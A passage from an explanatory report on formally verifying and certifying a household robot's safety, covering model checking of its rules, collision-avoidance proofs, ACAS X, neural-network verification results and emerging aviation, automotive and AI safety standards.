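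In *The fridge door is open*, Dixon, Webster and colleagues translated the rules by hand for another model checker, NuSMV. Their model includes the priorities that decide which rule goes first and records which rules a more urgent one may interrupt. It lets the readings from the doorbell, television and other sensors change at any moment, and has 130,593 reachable states. The table shows three of the seven properties they checked on a desktop computer.

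| Property | Result | Time | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the fridge door is open and the robot has not yet reported it, the robot will eventually go to the living room and do so | False | 11.1 s | A more urgent rule, such as answering the door, may go first |
| The same, once the robot has selected the fridge rule | True | 12.3 s | No other rule may interrupt it |
| If the user sends the robot to the kitchen, it will eventually get there | False | 7.7 s | A more urgent rule may go first or interrupt the trip |

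A property can be false in the model without the robot having a fault. For example, the model allows the doorbell to ring just as the fridge alert is due, and someone to close the fridge while the robot is at the door. The robot then never gives the alert, but the alert is no longer needed. The model also allows the doorbell to keep ringing while the fridge stays open and the food spoils. Engineers have to decide which of these cases are realistic and harmful, and then change either the rules or the property.

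An open fridge door can cut short the robot's reminder to take medicine, because the medicine rule is interruptible and has priority 50, while the fridge alert has priority 60. A model checker can establish whether the robot always repeats the reminder afterwards, but only if someone specifies this as a property to check.

Dixon and colleagues could not prove any of the properties proved in *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant*, an earlier paper by Webster, Dixon and colleagues. In the earlier model, the doorbell never rang and the person did one thing at a time, so only one rule could apply at any moment. It also left out priorities and interruptions. Both sets of results can be correct for their own models, but the later model is closer to a real house. A manufacturer that reported only the earlier proofs would mislead people about the robot.

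The rules may also change after delivery. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), whose case studies include the Care-O-bot, reports that the researchers also provided verification support for behaviours that users enter themselves. This seems essential for a household product, because users cannot be expected to foresee how a harmless-looking new rule will interact with 31 others.

### Correct decisions from false beliefs

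The servant robot's trained planner has no list of rules to check. Michael Fisher and Louise Dennis, who co-wrote the Luckcuck survey, favour a different design for autonomous systems, in which a small program called a rational agent makes the high-level decisions and leaves the details to other software, which may include learned components. The agent stores its beliefs, goals and intentions explicitly. If the camera network detects a person, for example, the agent gains the belief "person ahead".

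Researchers can write such an agent in the Gwendolen language and check it with AJPF, a model checker that runs the agent program itself. This avoids errors from translating the program into a separate model. Luckcuck and colleagues list applications to an autonomous satellite, a pilotless aircraft and a simulated rescue mission.

For the servant robot, engineers might prove that the agent never decides to drive forward while it believes a person is ahead. The checker tries every combination and order of beliefs that the engineers allow. Like the evidence for the protective stop, the result does not depend on how often the camera network is right.

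For the same reason, the proof does not show that the beliefs are true. If the owner is asleep on the floor under a blanket and the network classifies the shape as a rug, the agent has no belief that a person is ahead, so it drives forward and the property still holds. Fisher and Dennis accept this limit deliberately, because engineers cannot model a whole home exactly but can examine exactly how a program uses the information it has. People judge a human pilot similarly, by whether her decision was reasonable given what her instruments showed.

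This separation shows engineers which part of the robot still needs evidence. The perception network may report a person with a confidence of 0.6, but the decision agent needs a yes or no, so someone has to choose a threshold. That choice affects how often the robot hits people, and the proof does not cover it. The later section "Learned components and the rules for certifying software" describes attempts to verify the network itself.

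The value of the proof also depends on how much the agent decides. If the agent chooses only between "bring the drink" and "wait", and leaves the route to the trained planner, the proof shows little about collisions, and ruling those out requires a proof about the robot's motion.

### The obstacle-avoidance proof

Mitsch and colleagues consider a robot that drives forward along curves among obstacles. An obstacle may move in any direction and change direction at any time, but no faster than V. The robot has speed v, accelerates at up to A and brakes at b or more. Its controller makes a new decision at least every ε seconds. The robot may always brake, but it may speed up or choose a new curve only if every obstacle is more than a certain distance away.

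The worst case on a straight line determines this distance. The robot and an obstacle head directly towards each other, and the controller has just commanded full acceleration and cannot issue another command for ε seconds.

- During this time the robot covers εv + Aε²/2 and reaches a speed of v + Aε.
- It then brakes for (v + Aε)/b seconds, covering (v + Aε)²/(2b).
- Meanwhile the obstacle covers V(ε + (v + Aε)/b).

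Adding the three distances and collecting terms gives the condition

distance > v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

For the servant robot, v = 1 m/s, V = 1.6 m/s, b = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s. If its maximum acceleration A is 1 m/s², the distance is 0.25 + 0.80 + 0.40 = 1.45 m. With A = 0, the distance falls to 1.31 m, which equals the separation distance from the machine-safety formula before the 0.20 m allowance for reach and sensor error is added.

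At its top speed the robot cannot accelerate further, so A = 0 is appropriate. At 0.5 m/s it can still accelerate, and the distance is about 0.79 m instead of 0.67 m. A designer who put only the robot's current speed into the machine-safety formula would miss this difference.

The proof that switching at this limit keeps the robot safe uses an invariant: whenever the robot is moving, every obstacle is farther away than v²/(2b) + Vv/b, the combined distance the robot and the obstacle can cover while the robot brakes. The robot starts at rest, so the invariant holds at first.

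Suppose the robot brakes for s seconds. It covers vs − bs²/2 and the obstacle covers at most Vs, so the gap shrinks by at most vs − bs²/2 + Vs. The robot's speed falls to v − bs. Putting this speed into the invariant shows that the required distance shrinks by exactly the same amount, so the condition still holds.

If the robot accelerates instead, the test has already allowed enough distance for a full reaction time, so the condition still holds when the controller makes its next decision. The same argument applies to every later decision, so the robot never touches an obstacle while moving, however long it runs.

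The full proof also covers curved paths. Mitsch and colleagues carried it out in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. KeYmaera completed 85% of the proof steps automatically, but people had to supply the invariants. To keep the arithmetic manageable, the basic version measures the gap along two fixed axes and requires the full distance along at least one of them. As a result, the robot may have to stay up to 41% farther than necessary from an obstacle that is diagonal to it.

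The theorem holds however the robot chooses its route, so it can serve as the mathematical basis for an independent safety channel around a trained planner.

### Safe following distances for cars

Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in 2017. It is a set of rules for automated cars, and its best-known rule gives the minimum distance to the car in front. If the front car moves at speed w and can brake no harder than B, the distance is

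εv + Aε²/2 + (v + Aε)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

or zero if this is negative. The other symbols have the same meaning as before. The rule assumes that the car behind accelerates throughout its reaction time and then brakes at only b, while the car in front brakes as hard as it can. If the front car is stationary, the last term disappears, and the rest equals the robot condition for an obstacle that does not move.

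Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, or 108 km/h. The car behind reacts within 1 s, may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time and then brakes at 4 m/s². The safe distance between the cars depends strongly on the assumed braking of the car in front.

| What the front car does | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| Brakes at up to 4 m/s² | 47 m |
| Brakes at up to 8 m/s² | 103 m |
| Stops dead, for example by hitting a stationary lorry | 159 m |

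A driver who follows the common two-second rule leaves 60 m. Other cars would constantly cut in front of an automated car that kept 159 m in dense traffic, so its designers have to assume that the car ahead will not stop instantly.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) includes a proof that a car will not hit the car in front if it starts at a safe distance and begins the required braking in time whenever the distance becomes too short. The proof holds as long as the front car brakes no harder than assumed and the sensors measure the distance and both speeds correctly. Further rules cover sideways movement and right of way. In the model, there are no collisions if every car follows all the rules and stays within the assumed limits.

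RSS is largely about responsibility. It defines precisely when an automated car has done its part to avoid a collision, but it cannot stop someone from running into the car from behind. This definition suits roads better than homes, because drivers are licensed and share a highway code. A servant robot's owner never agreed to any limits on how she moves, and making her responsible for a collision would not protect her from injury.

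### ACAS X and its table of advisories

The FAA developed ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. When another aircraft comes too close, it gives the pilot an advisory, such as an instruction to climb or descend. It looks up the advisory in a very large table that an optimisation program calculated in advance. Nobody wrote the entries individually, so engineers cannot check them by reading the reasons for each one. The servant robot's trained network has the same problem.

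In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues published a proof that starts from the conditions under which an advisory is safe, rather than from the table. These conditions depend on assumptions about how quickly the pilot reacts and how strongly the aircraft accelerates. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the form of their theorem, which is that no collision will occur if the aircraft start in a safe situation and the system issues a new advisory only when that advisory is safe at that moment.

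*Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) describes a proof that surrounds aircraft with a zone shaped like a hockey puck. Viewing the encounter from the side reduces its three dimensions to a vertical distance and a horizontal one.

An advisory can be unsafe because it comes too late, as a simplified example shows. Two aircraft at the same height approach each other at a combined 400 m/s. They must not be within 150 m horizontally and 30 m vertically of each other at the same time. One pilot receives an advisory to climb at 7.6 m/s. She takes 5 s to react, and her aircraft then accelerates upwards at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity until it reaches that speed. If the aircraft are 8 km apart when she receives the advisory, she has climbed about 99 m by the time they are 150 m apart horizontally. If they are 4 km apart, she has climbed only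 23 m, which is less than the required 30 m.

Jeannin and colleagues compared their theorem with advisories from a development version of ACAS X and found cases in which the advisories conflicted with it. Such a conflict does not necessarily lead to a collision, because the theorem is about whether an advisory is safe without later correction, and ACAS X may still change its advice in time. But each conflict gives the developers a specific encounter to examine, as a counterexample from a model checker does.

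The comparison requires a formula that a computer can evaluate quickly. One version of the safe region requires the two aircraft to be far enough apart at every future moment, which is convenient for a proof but awkward to check for each entry in a table. The other version states the region's limits directly. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* shows how to transfer the safety proof from one version to the other.

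According to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners*, the original proof took hundreds of hours of manual work in the theorem prover. The 2022 method derives the direct formula from the aircraft's path automatically, which avoids repeating much of that work every time the assumed path changes.

The other pilot is another source of uncertainty. In the example, if he also climbs at 7.6 m/s after the same delay, the aircraft gain no separation. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) therefore treats the encounter as a game between two players. One pilot tries to avoid a collision, while the other decides independently and may get in the way, perhaps out of confusion. The servant robot's owner may also get in its way, because nobody tells her which way it is about to turn.

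### When the robot differs from its model

A proof about a model applies to a robot only if the robot and its surroundings behave as the model assumes. The obstacle-avoidance proof assumes that nobody moves faster than V, that the brakes always achieve b and that the controller never takes longer than ε. A child who runs down the corridor at 3 m/s breaks the assumption about speed. If the servant robot is at top speed and begins to stop when the child is 1.31 m away, they collide after 0.34 s, while the robot is still moving at about 0.5 m/s.

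Engineers can allow for some of these differences in the proof. Mitsch and colleagues prove versions of their theorem for a robot that knows its position or speed only approximately, or whose brakes are weaker than expected. Each version requires a larger distance. If spilled milk can halve the servant robot's braking, the required distance with A = 1 m/s² grows from 1.45 m to 2.63 m. The proof then covers wet floors, but the robot must also keep this distance on dry floors unless it can tell the two apart.

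The robot can also check the assumptions while it is running. Mitsch and colleagues describe ModelPlex, a method that derives these checks from the verified model by another proof. One kind of check examines the controller's commands before the robot carries them out. Another tests whether the model could have produced the change between successive sensor readings. If an obstacle has moved faster than V, or the robot has slowed less than it should have, the monitor starts a fail-safe action, such as a stop.

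This works well if the monitor detects the difference early enough. The servant robot needs 2.15 m to stop before a child running at 3 m/s reaches it. If the monitor detects the child's speed at 3 m, the robot stops in time, but a warning at 1.31 m changes nothing because the robot is already braking. The monitor depends on the sensors, so it also misses the black skirt.

A mismatch between model and machine can help locate a fault. In *Model Checking and Verification of Synchronisation Properties of Cobot Welding*, Murray, Anisi and colleagues (2024) examined a robot arm and a turntable that must move in step but sometimes fell out of sync, leaving uneven welds, especially around corners. The team modelled the software that selects the movement commands and assumed that the arm and turntable carried them out correctly. Under this assumption, the required properties held.

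Because the real welds were still poor, Murray and colleagues concluded that the assumption was wrong and that the hardware was not keeping up. They recalibrated the system, and the welds improved drastically. The proof was useful because it ruled out the modelled software as the cause, but the team already had bad welds to explain. A household robot's manufacturer should look for such mismatches between assumptions and hardware before an accident reveals them.

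A correct theorem can still be used incorrectly. Mitsch and colleagues list sample distances for moving obstacles, but these repeat the values for stationary ones. In one example, a robot and an obstacle each move at up to 1 m/s, the robot accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s², and its reaction time is 0.05 s. The list gives 0.61 m, while the proven formula gives 1.70 m. Engineers should calculate the distance from the formula and also test the finished robot.

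### When the property differs from safety

A proof can also establish a property other than the one people want. Mitsch and colleagues needed several definitions of a safe robot. In "static safety", the robot never hits a stationary obstacle. The proof above establishes "passive safety", in which the robot has always stopped before anything touches it. Passive safety still allows the robot to stop directly in front of someone who is hurrying.

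"Passive friendly safety" adds enough room for the other person to stop. If she walks at speed V, needs τ seconds to react and slows down at b_o, the extra distance is τV + V²/(2b_o). For an owner who walks at 1.6 m/s, reacts in 0.5 s and slows at 2 m/s², this comes to 1.44 m. The servant robot would then have to keep 2.89 m away at top speed, which is more than many rooms allow. A slower robot could keep a shorter distance, but the extra 1.44 m would remain because it depends only on the owner.

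"Passive orientation safety" makes the robot responsible only for obstacles it can see, provided that it can always stop within the area it has observed. This suits roads with lanes, where drivers know which way a vehicle is facing. It is less suitable in a bedroom, where the robot may fail to see a person lying on the floor below its laser beam.

A robot can satisfy a collision-avoidance property by never moving, so Mitsch and colleagues also prove that their robot can reach a waypoint and cross an intersection. They have to assume that the obstacle keeps moving at some minimum speed, because otherwise it could block the intersection forever. A person standing in a kitchen doorway violates this assumption, so the theorem does not guarantee that a household robot will get through.

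Engineers have to choose which properties to prove, and a theorem prover cannot make that choice for them. Writing a property as a formula helps because it exposes questions that ordinary language can hide. "The robot must not collide with people" could mean any of the definitions above, and might or might not include a person who walks into the robot. But nobody can formalise a hazard that everyone has overlooked, so the engineers need a thorough hazard analysis before they start, ideally with people who know how frail residents really use their homes.

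### State explosion and planning in real time

Model checking is also limited by how quickly the number of states grows as a model becomes more detailed. Each additional yes-or-no variable can double it. Adding ten independent yes-or-no sensors to the Care-O-bot model could increase its 130,593 states to 134 million, and 50 such sensors alone have about 10¹⁵ combinations of readings. Practical model checkers store states compactly and skip variables that cannot affect the property being checked, but they still cannot handle every detail of a house.

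Engineers therefore leave details out. Dixon and colleagues ignored delays of a minute or less. For a rule under which the robot suggests watching television only if that goal has been inactive for an hour, they tracked the hour in 15-minute steps. Murray and colleagues reduced a six-jointed arm to two joints, limited distances to −1, 0 and 1, and allowed at most four waypoints for the arm and two for the turntable. Such simplifications are reasonable if they do not affect the property being checked, but someone has to justify each one, because a fault such as a 20-second timing error cannot appear in a model that ignores delays of up to a minute.

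Theorem proving avoids counting states because a symbol such as V stands for every possible speed. But it takes a lot of human work, such as the hundreds of hours spent on ACAS X. Dividing the system is often better. Engineers can check the decision rules with a model checker and prove the braking condition separately, but they then have to show that the two parts are compatible.

Another way to keep the model small is to build a new one for each situation while the robot is running. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (Chandler, Porr and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to help a robot out of dead ends and around obstacles. The robot takes a laser scan of its immediate surroundings and builds a small model of the manoeuvres available to it. It then checks the claim that no sequence of manoeuvres leads past the obstacles. If the claim is false, the check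 produces a counterexample, which is a sequence that leads past them, and the robot uses this sequence as its plan.

Delay had been the main obstacle. An earlier system connected SPIN to a simulated car that had to overtake in heavy traffic. The check took only about 20 ms, but preparing the model and exchanging messages with the simulator brought the total delay to about 3 s. At top speed, the servant robot would travel 2 cm during the check and 3 m during the whole delay.

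Chandler and colleagues built a small model checker into the robot's program so that the robot need not compile a new model before each plan. The checker runs in real time on a low-powered device and uses no precomputed data. In their experiments, the robot performed significantly better than one that could plan only one step ahead and could therefore become trapped in a corner.

The method does not yet steer the robot towards a destination, so the servant robot could not use it alone to fetch a drink. Chandler and colleagues also assume that the surroundings stay as they were in the snapshot, that the robot moves accurately enough and that errors in the laser readings remain within known limits. The owner breaks the first assumption whenever she gets up from her chair, so the robot would have to keep checking its surroundings while it followed the plan, and would still need its protective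 stop.

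## Learned components and the rules for certifying software

None of the proofs described so far covers how the servant robot's camera network works internally. Each either holds regardless of the network's output or assumes that the output is correct. A manufacturer that wants to rely on the network to detect people needs evidence about the network itself, and the established rules for such evidence assume that people wrote the software line by line.

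### How DO-178C builds confidence in a program

DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011, lists what developers of aircraft software must do and record. The amount of work depends on how serious the consequences of a software error could be. Level A, for software that could cause a catastrophic failure condition, has 71 objectives, while Level D, for minor consequences, has 26. The standard does not assign failure rates to these levels.

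Developers first write high-level requirements, which describe what the software must do. They refine these into low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to turn directly into code. They record which requirement each piece of code implements, so that they can find requirements that have not been implemented and code that may do something nobody asked for. At Level A, someone other than the author must do many of the checks.

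For example, a requirement for the servant robot might be that it may drive only if its path is clear and it either has its arm folded or is in slow mode. The programmer writes this as one decision with three conditions:

may drive = path clear AND (arm folded OR slow mode)

Testers derive their tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. This measurement is called structural coverage. At Level C, every statement must run at least once. At Level B, every decision must also come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for which the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself while the others stay the same. Four tests are enough here:

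| Test | Path clear | Arm folded | Slow mode | May drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the path, tests 1 and 3 only in the arm, and tests 3 and 4 only in slow mode. Testing every combination would take eight tests. A decision with ten independent conditions can need as few as 11 tests instead of 1,024.

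Full coverage does not prove that the code is right. If the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "(path clear AND arm folded) OR slow mode", all four tests still give the expected results and satisfy MC/DC for the faulty line, but in slow mode the robot now drives even when something is in its way. A test with a blocked path, an extended arm and slow mode switched on would expose the mistake, and it could replace test 2 without any loss of coverage. The path must be clear in every mode, so a tester who works from the requirement has a good reason to include this test. A reviewer might also notice the brackets. DO-178C relies on these checks together, and each of them needs a written requirement to compare the code with.

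### Why the steps lose their meaning for a network

A neural network consists of many simple units. A typical unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Programmers write the code for this arithmetic, but training sets the weights by adjusting them until the network gives the right answers on labelled examples.

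The manufacturer can write a high-level requirement, such as "detect every person within 3 m", but cannot refine it into low-level requirements, because nobody knows how to write the rule for recognising a person. That is why the manufacturer trained a network. The EU's aviation safety agency acknowledges that requirements passed down from level to level may not fully describe what such a system does (EASA, 2026).

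Without low-level requirements, an engineer can trace a learned component's multiplication routine to a requirement but not its individual weights, because no single weight implements "detect people on the floor". Review is limited in the same way, since a second programmer can spot a misplaced bracket but can't tell that a weight of 0.213 should have been 0.187.

Structural coverage becomes trivial to achieve because the network runs the same instructions on every image. A single photograph of an empty wall executes every statement. The only decision is whether a unit's sum is positive, and with thousands of units, one photograph will almost certainly produce both outcomes. This decision has only one condition, so MC/DC is complete as well. The manufacturer could therefore report 100% coverage at the strictest level without testing the network on any image of a person.

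One proposed substitute is to count how many units have been active in at least one test. This is harder to satisfy but is still a weak measure of how thoroughly the network has been tested, because the network's output depends on which units are active together. A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive units, although many can never occur. A modest set of photographs could activate every unit and leave nearly all the possible combinations untested.

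DO-178C is still useful for the code that runs the network. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reproduces the international report ISO/IEC TR 5469, distinguishes the C++ libraries under a network, which engineers can review by the existing rules, from the trained model, which usually needs additional methods or has no adequate ones. Evidence from reviewing the code shows that the robot computes the network's answer correctly, but not that the answer itself is correct.

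### Bounding a network's outputs

Neural-network verification is a form of reachability analysis. The engineer specifies a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and the software calculates bounds on the network's outputs across all inputs in the set.

Suppose a very small network sets the servant robot's speed according to the position x of an obstacle, where x runs from −1 (far left) through 0 (straight ahead) to 1 (far right). One unit computes max(0, x) and another computes max(0, −x). The output is their sum, in metres per second. The engineers want to prove that the speed never exceeds 1 m/s.

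The simplest method carries the range of x through the network. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows both units to reach 1 together, which would require the obstacle to be on both sides at once. The verifier therefore splits the problem by the sign of x. If x is negative or zero, the first unit is zero, and if x is positive, the second unit is zero. In both cases the speed lies between 0 and 1 m/s, which proves the property for every position of the obstacle.

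In the worst case, each additional unit doubles the number of cases. Practical verifiers compute tighter bounds and split only the units that could be either active or inactive over the given inputs. They also search for a counterexample, an input that violates the property.

Guy Katz and colleagues published an early verifier of this kind, Reluplex, in 2017. They applied it to 45 networks trained to replace the large table of advisories in ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 units in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds, and its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories. One property is that the network must not advise that there is no conflict when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Some checks took seconds, while others took days or never finished.

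Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for thirteen tools on thousands of checks, including 186 on the old ACAS Xu networks with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools completed all 186. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47, so the networks do not have all the properties that their developers wanted.

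The table shows the best result by a single tool on some of the competition's problems. "Parameters" are the numbers set during training, mostly weights.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 state variables | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 physical quantities | 139 | 47 | 0 |
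| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 pixel values | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 pixel values | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 pixel values | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but the winning tool proved all 18 of its properties, so results do not simply get worse with size. Some of those properties allow only a single pixel to change. The other rows are not success rates for typical networks either. For the 100-class classifiers, for example, the team that proposed the problems also competed, and it left out images that a basic method could already verify.

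The networks that control the newest robots are much larger. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "bring the tea", and produces movements for the robot. OpenVLA, released in 2024, has 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as VGG16. SmolVLA, a deliberately small model from 2025, has 450 million. These models are built on transformers, a type of network that is particularly hard to verify. The competition includes two image-recognising transformers, but their designers reduced them to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, while OpenVLA has roughly 100,000 times as many. The two reduced transformers recognise only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

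A manufacturer would also have to trust the verifier. Under DO-178C, developers must qualify a tool if they rely on its output without checking it. In the competition, eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once. The winner did so only once. The second-placed tool had no such errors, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it in two months. A good competition record is encouraging, but it cannot replace the requirements and reviews that qualification demands. Rounding is another difficulty, because many verifiers model the network with exact numbers, while the network runs with rounded ones. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that others can check, which would reduce the need to trust the tool.

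### Small pixel changes and missed people

Most of the image properties in the competition concern local robustness. The engineer takes one photograph that the network classifies correctly and allows every pixel to change by up to a small amount, ε. The verifier then tries to prove that the classification stays the same for all these images. Such a proof protects against faint camera noise and against attackers who alter an image in ways people would not notice.

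Even this modest property is hard to achieve. Two networks of the same design in the competition were among the best of their kind. The first, trained to withstand changes of 2/255 of the brightness range, classified 83.5% of its test images correctly, but a verifier could also prove the answer stable for only 66.0%. For the second, with changes of 8/255, about 3% of the range, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

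The changes are also tiny compared with what happens in a home. When the owner turns her head or a cloud covers the sun, many pixels change by far more than 3%. One set of problems in the competition is closer to robotics, because the tools check whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves. The best tools proved this in 93 of 100 cases and found a counterexample in six, but the movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. At top speed and 25 images a second, the servant robot moves 4 cm between images, about 4,000 times as far.

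A robust network can also be consistently wrong. If it mistakes the owner under her blanket for a rug in one image and in every slightly altered version of that image, it still counts as robust around that image. Engineers normally test robustness around images that the network already gets right, so this case would not appear in their results.

The manufacturer wants the network to report a person whenever the image shows one. To check this, a verifier needs a mathematical condition on pixel values that defines which images show a person. Even a small colour image, 52 pixels square, contains 8,112 values with 256 possible levels each, so the number of possible images has more than 19,500 digits. The condition would have to pick out every image that shows a person, in any posture, clothing or light, and no others. A formula that did this would itself be a perfect person detector, and the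 manufacturer could install it in place of the network.

ACAS Xu doesn't have this problem because its inputs are physical quantities. "The other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching" can be written as ranges of angles, distances and speeds. The same is true of the control systems in the table. Their verifiers checked safety conditions over a range of states instead of around individual examples.

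Researchers have tried to give images such quantities as well. In one competition problem, a second network generates pictures of a vehicle from its distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings. The verifier treats the two networks as one and checks whether the estimated distance stays close to the real one. Of the problem's 21 properties, the best tools proved eight and found counterexamples to twelve. An equivalent for the servant robot might generate people from their height, posture and distance. The proof would then cover every person the generator can draw, but it wouldn't cover a person under a blanket if the generator never produces one. Someone would also have to show that real people look like the drawings.

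Verification is therefore most useful for small networks with physical inputs, such as one that sets the robot's braking force from its speed and load. For the camera network, it can confirm some useful properties, but not the one the owner's safety depends on.

### What the industries propose to accept instead

The aviation and car industries and the general standards bodies are working on rules for learned components. A joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, began with a gap analysis, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which examines why aviation's existing standards are not reliable for learned components. The table shows the progress of the main documents.

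| Document | Field | Status | Evidence or limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 and Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Aviation | Proposals of November 2025 and June 2026 | Representative data, a declared operating domain, tests of robustness, monitoring in service |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Aircraft systems and equipment | Draft issued for comment in August 2025 | Requirements for the data and the trained model |
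| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Published in December 2024 | A safety argument supported by controls on the data, the training and the use |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | All industries | Published in January 2024, as guidance only | Limits that depend on the technology and its role |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | All industries | In preparation | Requirements to build on TR 5469 |

EASA's proposals respond to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that NPA 2025-07 contains general specifications and that a second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to incorporate them into the rules for each area of aviation. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish ARP6983 in June 2026, but the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gave the end of December.

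All these documents emphasize data. EASA asks how developers selected, labelled and protected their data sets, and whether the data represent the conditions in which the system will operate. For the servant robot, a data requirement might state that 5% of the images must show a person on the floor, in all lighting conditions and partly covered in half of the cases. Engineers can write such a requirement, trace it to the images and have a second person check it, so part of the DO-178C method still applies. But the list of scenes can be incomplete, just as a list of requirements can. Images collected from many real homes offer some protection because they include scenes nobody thought to list.

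The operating domain is a written statement of where and when the system may work. The servant robot's domain might allow a single floor with the lights on and exclude homes with small children. A narrower domain makes it easier to collect representative data, but the robot then has to recognise when it has left the domain. The robot can use a light sensor to detect that the lights are off, but it needs another learned component to detect that a small child is visiting.

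EASA also asks whether the tests included abnormal and borderline conditions, and how the operator would notice if performance declined after delivery. The later section "Measuring failure rates by testing and operation" covers how much testing would be enough.

ISO/PAS 8800 gives carmakers similar guidance and connects it to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Developers have to build a structured argument that the learned component's remaining errors do not create an unreasonable risk. This is more flexible than a checklist but leaves more to the assessor's judgement.

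TR 5469 is mainly about architecture. It divides AI technology into three classes:

- Class I covers technology that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards.
- Class II covers technology for which they need additional methods, and such methods exist.
- Class III covers technology for which no sufficient methods are known.

The report also grades how the technology is used, from A to D. Applied to the servant robot, the grades might look like this:

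| Usage level | Role of the learned component | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Works inside the safety function | The camera network decides when to trigger the protective stop |
| B | Helps only during development | A language model drafts the rule for the protective distance |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The planner's choice of route affects how often the stop has to act |
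| D | Cannot affect the safety function | A network on a separate computer chooses the music |

Class III technology is acceptable only at level D, and so are components that continue to learn in service. At the other levels, all learning must take place during development. A protective stop does not automatically put the planner at level D, because a planner that steers at the owner more often makes the stop act more often, and the report gives such an increase as an example of level C. The manufacturer would therefore have to show that the planner belongs in Class I or II, or separate it well enough that it falls under level D. The Bureau of Indian Standards notes that a deep-learning model is more likely to be in Class II or III, so a particular planner's class depends on how much its developers can show about it.

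TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers this scheme only as an example. TS 22440 is meant to set requirements on the subject. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around an AI system, and AI as a tool for designing and verifying safety functions. Part 3 will contain worked examples. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, ended on 11 April 2026.

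### Whether a safety function should learn

Some engineers would exclude learned components from all safety functions. The older standards tend towards this position. IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, and TR 5469 notes that some standards forbid AI. The case for exclusion is that a safety function needs a specification, and that evidence about data is only indirect evidence about behaviour. When a laser sensor fails to detect black wool, an engineer can measure the failure, explain it and predict which other fabrics will cause it. When a network misses a person, the engineer often cannot say why, or which other people it will miss.

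Others would certify learned components using the new kinds of evidence, because conventional sensors leave some hazards uncovered. The servant robot's protective stop cannot detect an arm below the laser beam, however it is set, but a neural network using camera images might. EASA argues that some AI applications reduce risks in ways that conventional methods cannot. Excluding learned components also harms the people whom a network would have detected but the simple sensor did not.

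The disagreement is partly about whether there is a simple alternative to a learned component. On a press, the safety system only has to detect whether something is in the opening, which a light curtain can do. An automated car at motorway speed has to recognise a pedestrian more than 100 m away and predict whether she is about to step into the road, and no similarly simple sensor can do that. This helps to explain why carmakers already have ISO/PAS 8800 while machine builders have mostly managed without learned safety functions.

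For the servant robot, it matters more whether the network can add protection or remove it. Suppose the protective stop misses one person in 10,000, and the camera network can also slow or stop the robot. If the network detects nine out of ten of the people the stop misses, only one person in 100,000 remains undetected. If it detects none of them, the owner is no worse off, apart from some needless stops. TR 5469 allows for such a role at level C, where the technology clearly reduces the risk further and its failure is not critical. The manufacturer should leave the network out when calculating the protective stop's PL, and should not use it to justify raising the robot's speed.

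A network that can cancel a stop or shorten the protective distance is different because its mistakes remove protection, as with the thermal cameras described earlier. None of the evidence available in late 2026 seems strong enough to justify letting a camera network do this in a frail person's home. The manufacturer may still be tempted to allow it, since the robot would make far fewer needless stops.

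## Calculating the probability of failure from a model

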